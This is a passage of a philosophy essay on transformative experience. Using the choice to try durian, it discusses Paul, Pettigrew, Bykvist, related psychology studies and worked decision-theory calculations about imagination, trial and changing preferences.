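At Edge, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked Paul about foods that you have never eaten but can imagine from ingredients you know, such as a raspberry and avocado milkshake. Crockett cited a 2013 brain-imaging experiment by Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Tim Behrens. The researchers devised 13 combinations of familiar foods, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, and pesto with Nutella. Nineteen volunteers saw the combinations but did not taste or smell them. In a scanner, they chose between pairs of combinations, knowing that they would have to eat one of their choices. In a separate task, they imagined two of the combinations and the ingredients of each.

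The imagination task relied on brain cells responding less strongly to something they have just responded to. If people imagine tea jelly by recalling tea and jelly, their brains should respond less strongly to tea jelly when they have just imagined tea than when they have just imagined avocado. The researchers found this pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The pattern faded as the volunteers went on imagining the same foods. It was also weaker in another 19 volunteers who had tasted every combination beforehand, although in the prefrontal cortex this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

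After the scan, an auction measured how much the volunteers would pay for each combination. The two groups did not differ significantly in the average value they gave the foods in the imagination task. This is only weak evidence that people can value a food accurately before tasting it, because the groups were small enough to miss a real difference, and similar averages do not show that any individual judged correctly. No volunteer valued the same food both before and after tasting it. The experiment supports the claim that people value an untried mixture by recalling its parts, but it does not show how accurate they are.

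Some invented numbers show what else you would need to know about durian. On the scale where pineapple is worth 6 to you, suppose that you value custard at 7 and would value a smell of onions with your breakfast at −4. You might then estimate durian like this:

V(durian) = 7 − 4 + i + u

Here i is the effect of combining the parts, which can be large, as when you drink orange juice after brushing your teeth. The other unknown, u, is the value of anything in the new food that you have never tasted. For tea jelly, u is 0 if you know both tea and jelly, and other odd mixtures you have tried give you some idea of i. If durian were also a mixture of foods you know, and i were between −5 and 2, durian would be worth between −2 and 5, and you should order pineapple. But if u could be anything from −3 to 3, durian would be worth between −5 and 8, and you could no longer choose on the basis of the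 estimate. The brain-imaging experiment used only foods for which u is 0.

Paul gave Crockett much the same answer. She said people can sometimes imagine a new experience by combining parts of past ones, depending on what they have experienced before. This does not seem to work for other experiences, she said, such as having a child. She left open which experiences people can imagine this way, and why.

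### Learning from scratch

Paul later worked on this question with psychologists. In their 2024 paper, *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis, Paul and colleagues described the avocado and raspberry milkshake as a new variant of a familiar kind of experience, and seeing red for the first time as a new kind. They also proposed a way to measure the difference. If an experience is of a new kind, what you learned before should give you no advantage in learning to deal with it.

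They tested this in a computer simulation based on *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about a two-dimensional world. A simulated agent moves around a flat 10-by-10 grid and has to work out which of four shapes is there. It can see the shape only from the side, as a line, so it learns to move around it. The researchers then moved the agent either to a larger, 12-by-12 flat grid or to a three-dimensional world, where it could jump up and look down at the shape. They measured how long the agent took to find a good strategy in the new world. For comparison, they repeated the test with an agent whose old strategy they had scrambled, so that it started with the same amount of information but none of it was useful. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

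In the larger flat world, the agent with its old strategy intact took 8.35 seconds on average, and the scrambled agent took 73.05. In the three-dimensional world, the times were 6.70 and 6.78 seconds. The agent's knowledge of flat worlds cut learning time by almost 90% in another flat world but made no reliable difference in the three-dimensional one.

In an online study, the researchers also asked fifty people to imagine that they were circles who had always lived in the flat world. The participants judged that the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine than the larger flat one, would change their behaviour more, and would be harder to describe to their friends at home.

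Part of the simulation result may have a simpler explanation. In three dimensions the agent only needs to jump up and look down, and it learns this so quickly that earlier knowledge can save it little time. A more basic limit is that "knowledge" here means a strategy for reaching a goal. The agent does not know what anything is like, and the study did not test tastes, though it suggests a way to do so. If people who eat a lot of strong cheese learned to tell durian varieties apart by taste faster than people who do not, that would be evidence that durian is partly familiar to them.

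Ongchoco and colleagues also treat the difference between new variants and new kinds as a matter of degree. A new experience may make some of your knowledge useless but require only small changes to the rest. This fits Cath's grades better than it fits the premise that you know nothing about what durian is like until you eat it.

### What counts as a new kind of experience?

At Edge, the psychologist Laurie Santos worried that Paul's argument would apply to everything. Choices change what people later prefer, so Santos would have a small transformative experience every time she picked a cookie from the plate. Paul replied that she thinks in terms of "experiential, natural kinds", groups of experiences that belong together because of how they feel. Paul has eaten chocolate chip cookies before, so she knows well enough what the next one will be like to make a decision, even though she lacks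 the fine-grained experience of that particular cookie. But she admitted that the problem returns if you change the context and the stakes.

The psychologist David Pizarro then asked why a cookie should be classed as a "chocolate chip cookie" and not as a "baked good in Connecticut". The same cookie fits both a familiar kind and an unfamiliar one, so you need a reason to choose between them. Pizarro suggested that Paul could instead rank experiences by how much of them a person already knows. Someone who has been in severe pain might know, say, 5% of what it is like to be a mother. He did not think Paul would accept this, because she wants to say that some experiences are unknowable in advance. He also doubted that people can tell beforehand which experiences those are. Paul answered, partly as a joke, that you might have to have a transformative experience to know what having one is like.

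Pizarro's question matters for durian because growers produce many cultivars, which differ in sweetness, bitterness and strength of smell. Monthong, a popular Thai cultivar, is fairly mild, and the Malaysian Musang King is richer and more bitter. If the relevant kind is "durian", a diner who has eaten Monthong can judge how much they would value Musang King. If each cultivar is a separate kind, someone who has eaten durian all their life is in the same position as the tourist with each new cultivar. If the kind is "sweet food with a terrible smell", a tourist who has eaten another food like that already knows what the kind is like.

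Cath gives a good reason not to divide experiences too finely. He imagines Stephanie, who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is wondering whether to go again. No two holidays on Skye are exactly alike, but it would be absurd to conclude that her memories are no guide. Paul would agree, and her reply about the cookie relies on the same point. But if one holiday can be a guide to another without being exactly like it, then how good a guide an experience is depends on how similar it is to the new one, which is a matter of degree. Musang King is no doubt more like Monthong than like blue cheese. That makes Monthong the better guide, but it doesn't show that blue cheese is no guide at all.

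Cath concludes that there is no fixed list of transformative experiences, because whether an experience is transformative depends on how well a particular person can model it at the time. Durian might then be transformative for a tourist who has eaten only mild food, and much less so for someone who is used to bad smells and likes cheese. The tourist could also improve their model before breakfast by asking what durian resembles and trying some of those foods. Cath warns that this is often difficult, because people differ in how well they can imagine new experiences, descriptions can be misleading, and a person may have had no similar experience.

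## How does trying durian differ from a choice that changes who you are?

You learn something new when you first taste durian, but you will probably still care about the same things. Paul is more interested in experiences that are also personally transformative, meaning they change your core preferences or who you take yourself to be. In her strict use, a transformative experience both teaches you something new and changes you in this way. Her main examples are becoming a vampire and becoming a parent.

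### Vampires and parents

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul imagines that one painless bite would turn you into a vampire forever. You would be immortal, strong and fast, but have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. Your friends, whose interests and views were once like yours, have all become vampires and love it. They say that modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens, but that they can't explain to a human what being a vampire is like. If you refuse, you will never have another chance.

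In Paul's vampire example, your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Their enthusiasm may only show that the bite makes people enjoy being vampires. This worry hardly arises with durian. Someone who tells you it is delicious has probably kept the rest of their tastes, and can compare it with foods you both like.

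Parenthood is Paul's main real-life case. At Edge, she said that one of the most important parts of becoming a parent is the attachment to the actual child you produce. What that attachment is like depends heavily on the child, so you can't know it before the child exists. Having a child can also change what you care about. In her précis, Paul writes that some parents get roughly what they expected, while others find that the mix of joy and difficulty doesn't suit them. Still others are surprised by it but change in ways that lead them to welcome it.

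Trying durian differs from a choice that changes who you are in four ways: it doesn't change your core preferences, little is at stake, you can go back to other fruit, and you can try a bite first. These features do not always go together. Paul told the Edge audience that the vampire choice is high-stakes because it is personally transformative, but a choice can be high-stakes for other reasons. For example, durian could be fatal to someone with a severe allergy, even though trying it would not change their values.

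Being able to reverse a choice is also different from being able to try it first. You can return home after emigrating, but you learn little about living abroad from a fortnight's holiday beforehand. Even a choice you can reverse may change you permanently. A soldier can leave the army and still be changed by having fought. You can't forget the taste of durian at will either, but knowing it doesn't stop you from enjoying pineapple.

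### Ten breakfasts

Being able to try durian first matters most when you will face the same choice again. Suppose you will have ten breakfasts in Thailand, and the invented values from the one-off choice still apply. Pineapple is worth 6 each time, and durian is worth 10 if you like it and −4 if you don't, with an equal chance of either. Eating pineapple every day is worth 60 in total.

Suppose you order durian on the first day, and one taste settles whether you like it. If you like it, you eat it every day, for a total of 100. If you don't, you go back to pineapple, for a total of −4 + 9 × 6 = 50. The average is 75, which is 15 more than you'd get from eating pineapple every day, even though pineapple is the better choice if you consider only the first breakfast.

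If p is your credence that you will like durian and n is the number of breakfasts, then:

V(try durian once) = p × 10n + (1 − p) × (6n − 10)

This is greater than 6n, the value of always eating pineapple, when p is greater than 5/(2n + 5). For a single breakfast the threshold is 5/7, as before. For ten it is only 1/5, so you should try durian even if you think you will probably dislike it. Even if you needed three tastes to be sure, trying durian would still be worth 65 on average, compared with 60 for always eating pineapple.

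But if the hotel made you eat your first order at all ten breakfasts, durian would be worth either 100 or −40, an average of 30, and pineapple would be the better choice. Parenthood is more like this version. Looking after a friend's baby can teach you what interrupted sleep is like, but on Paul's account it can't give you the attachment you would feel to your own child. You have to have a child to experience that, and the child will still need a parent if you find that you dislike being one.

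The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such "big decisions" before Paul, recommended easing into them where possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a couple who live together before marrying, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way out. Prospective parents can also prepare gradually, but they can't have a child in stages.

A trial has a further problem if it changes the person who takes it. After a bite of durian, you judge the fruit by much the same preferences as before. But if Dracula let you try being a vampire for a week, you would end the week with a vampire's preferences and use them to decide whether to stay a vampire. If he made you human again before you decided, you might remember that blood had thrilled you but no longer see why. You would have learned something about being a vampire, but you would still have to decide which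 preferences to judge it by.

### Whose preferences count?

At Edge, Paul described someone who loves their life without children, has no desire for any, and thinks of themselves as essentially child-free. In this example, every parent they know tells them, and all the research indicates, that having a child would change their mind, and that they would then think parenthood far better than their current life.

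This person has excellent evidence about how much they would value parenthood. If they should do whatever will give them the highest utility afterwards, they should have a child. Paul objects that this would mean rejecting their current self and replacing it with a future one, and she concludes that rationality can involve "a kind of self-alienation". In the discussion, the psychologist David Rand suggested that natural selection gives people reason to expect they will be glad they had children. Paul replied that this still tells people to replace their current selves, and that it is deeply problematic to call someone irrational for not choosing to have a child.

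By contrast, if you learned for certain that you would love durian, you would simply have a good reason to order it.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between present and future preferences. He had been trying for years to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions for all of them. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an act A is:

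V(A) = Σ p(S) × [w₁U₁(A, S) + … + wₙUₙ(A, S)]

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of your selves at different times, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights you give them, which add up to 1. p(S) is your present credence in S. Pettigrew averages only the utilities because your present credences can already reflect evidence about what your other selves believe. If you used only your present utilities, your other selves could complain that you had ignored what they want.

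Suppose the child-free person now values life without children at 7 and parenthood at 2. If they had a child, they would come to value parenthood at 9. If they didn't, their values would stay the same. Let w be the weight of the present self and 1 − w the weight of the future self, leaving past selves out. Then:

V(no child) = 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

V(child) = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

With equal weights, having a child is worth 5.5, so the person should remain child-free. Having a child is the better choice only if w is less than 2/7, or about 0.29.

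Pettigrew does not say exactly what the weights should be. In his 2021 Open for Debate blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that you owe some weight to your future selves because your decision affects them, and perhaps some to past selves who made sacrifices for you. He allows that you may favour your present self a little, and accepts that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". It can therefore be rational to adopt a child you don't currently want. In the book he also grants that his method can give different answers depending on how much detail you use to describe the outcomes, so he proposes using enough to include everything that any of your selves will care about.

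In a 2022 review of the book, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats future selves like other people, when the difficulty is to see a future self as yourself. She also doubts that you can compare utilities between such different selves. That comparison can change the result in the example, because if the parent's 9 amounted to only 6 on the present self's scale, having a child would be the worse choice whatever the weights.

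Pettigrew offers ways to put the preferences of your different selves on a common scale, but even if one of them works, the answer can still depend on how much weight you give each self. With durian you rarely need to choose weights, because what you want from breakfast barely changes from one day to the next.

### Refining the values you already have

The child-free person might hope to settle the question by thinking harder about what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that such reflection is worthwhile under certain conditions. They consider a person who starts with the act they currently rank highest, notices two ways of doing it, and works out how much they value each.

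Suppose you value ordering pineapple at 6, and then realise that you could have it plain or with chilli salt. You might find that one version is worth 8 to you and the other 4. If you had not thought about it, you might have got either one. Now you can choose the better version and gain 2. In general, if the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that doing the act would have meant doing it the first way, then:

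E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = U(A)

E stands for the expected value before you reflect, and U(A) is the value you currently give the act. The proof requires that you think the two versions might differ in value and that you aren't certain which one you would have done. It also requires what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle, which says that your current value for the act must equal the value you expect to give it after reflection. Finally, reflecting must not itself reduce the value you end up with. If each round reduces it by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, you should stop once the next gain is smaller than that amount.

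The theorem doesn't show that you should try durian. You can choose whether your pineapple is salted, but not whether you will like durian. The ten-breakfast calculation relies on an older idea, the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I.J. Good proved that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. The first durian is worth 3 less on average than pineapple, so the evidence isn't free, but it helps you choose better for the nine breakfasts that follow.

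The theorem also does not show that the child-free person should become a parent. London and Mohseni say that they are modelling how a person comes to understand their existing commitments more clearly, not the changes of preference that interest Paul. The child-free person's expected change in preference would also violate the reflection principle, because they value parenthood at 2 now and expect to value it at 9 later. Thinking about the choice could still help them find out what they like about their present life, and whether some kinds of family life would preserve it.

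### Choosing to find out

Paul thinks it can be rational to have a child or become a vampire. She proposes asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, instead of how good that life would be. She calls this discovery a revelation, and you can want it whether or not the experience is pleasant. In her précis, Paul says there can be value even in suffering and hardship. You can also rationally choose not to find out.

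For durian, you can add the value of finding out how it tastes to the one-off calculation. If that value is r, ordering durian is worth 3 + r, and you should order it if r is greater than 3. At the next breakfast r is 0, because you already know the taste.

Bykvist accepts curiosity as a reason to try durian, but he thinks it would usually sound "frivolous and self-absorbed" to say you became a parent or joined a war because you wanted to know how it felt. The war may be unjust, and having a child creates a new person and can greatly affect your career. Paul agrees that these things matter, but holds that subjective value is still among the most important considerations in many large decisions. Bykvist takes her proposal to apply only where you can set moral and practical concerns aside, and he doubts that many life-changing decisions allow this.

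The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that Paul could reply that Bykvist's complaint is partly moral, and would also apply to someone who had a child only because they expected to enjoy it. That is fair, but it shows only that curiosity may be no worse a motive than enjoyment. The entry also raises the worry that curiosity doesn't help when both options are new. A tourist who has never tasted durian or jackfruit will discover something whichever they order. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that Paul's proposal gives no way to value one revelation above another.

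Bykvist's most serious objection is that you may not know the value of the revelation either. If you have never discovered what parenthood is like, you don't know how that discovery would feel, so on Paul's account you can't say what r is.

One answer Bykvist considers on Paul's behalf is that all revelations feel much the same, so you can judge a new one by those you have had. He finds this implausible, because learning how Vegemite tastes felt quite different to him from learning what it is like to be a parent. Paul also holds that how an experience feels can depend on what it is about, which makes it hard for her to claim that such different discoveries feel alike.

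Alternatively, Paul could say that revelations differ but are similar in the ways that matter for their value. Bykvist replies that the same would then be true of experiences. If you can use past discoveries to estimate the value of discovering what parenthood is like, you may also be able to use past experiences of love, devotion and lost sleep to estimate the value of parenthood. You would then no longer need to choose based on revelation. He says Paul must show why revelations are easier to value than the experiences they reveal.

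You can plausibly estimate r, the value of finding out what durian tastes like, even if you have little idea whether you will like it. Reports about the taste conflict, but trying it will satisfy your curiosity either way. If you have usually been glad to find out how a strange food tastes, including foods you disliked, you have a fair idea of r. This reasoning works less well for parenthood, because the discovery takes years and may change how much you value having made it.

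Bykvist's own solution is to drop the idea that a revelation is valuable because of how it feels. Most people who are curious about durian just want to know how it tastes. They may think they will like it, want to impress their friends, or enjoy collecting new tastes. They can weigh this wish against cost, safety and morality as they would any other, without first reframing the choice. Bykvist says this would be a radical break from Paul's framework, because the diner no longer has to imagine how anything will feel.

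### Acquired tastes

Some people dislike durian at first and come to love it. Their preferences have changed, but the experience isn't normally personally transformative by Paul's definition, which requires a change in a core preference or in how you define yourself. Most people who learn to like a fruit still care about the same people, work and principles.

Bykvist suggests explaining the difference by distinguishing tastes from ideals. His love of fermented cabbage is a taste. He wants to eat it in the future, but only if he still likes it then, and if he stops liking it, he will have no reason to regret eating something else. Honesty is an ideal for him, because he wants to be honest in the future even if he one day stops caring about honesty. He illustrates the point with an old joke about a man who is glad he doesn't like fermented cabbage, because if he did, he would eat something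 he hates.

If your dislike of durian is only a taste, you can count your later enjoyment in full. Suppose your first two durians are worth −4 each, and every one after that is worth 10. Over ten breakfasts you would get −8 + 80 = 72, which is better than the 60 you would get from pineapple. If you needed three bad breakfasts to acquire the taste, the total would be 58, and pineapple would be the better choice.

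This assumes that pineapple would still be worth 6 to you afterwards, which may not be true if a new taste spoils old ones. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book would no longer meet them. She will regret her decision whether or not she writes it. Learning to appreciate good wine can similarly make cheap wine less enjoyable, although the drinker may not miss that pleasure.

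Tastes in food can also involve ideals. A vegetarian who believes that eating meat is wrong would not be reassured to hear that they would soon enjoy it. Callard discusses people who set out to become wine connoisseurs when they can't yet appreciate what connoisseurs value but want to come to care about it. Someone who did this with durian, and eventually moved to Malaysia to be near the best orchards, might well say that the fruit had changed who they were. The change would have come from years of eating and learning about durian, and the first bite might not have felt important.

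The same distinction applies to the child-free person. If they mainly dislike noise and interrupted sleep, their preference may be a taste, and it is good news that parenthood would make them mind these things less. If they believe their life should be devoted to something else, that is an ideal, and they have no reason to abandon it just because parenthood would make them do so. Many people who don't want children probably have both kinds of preference, and may find it hard to tell which matters more to them.
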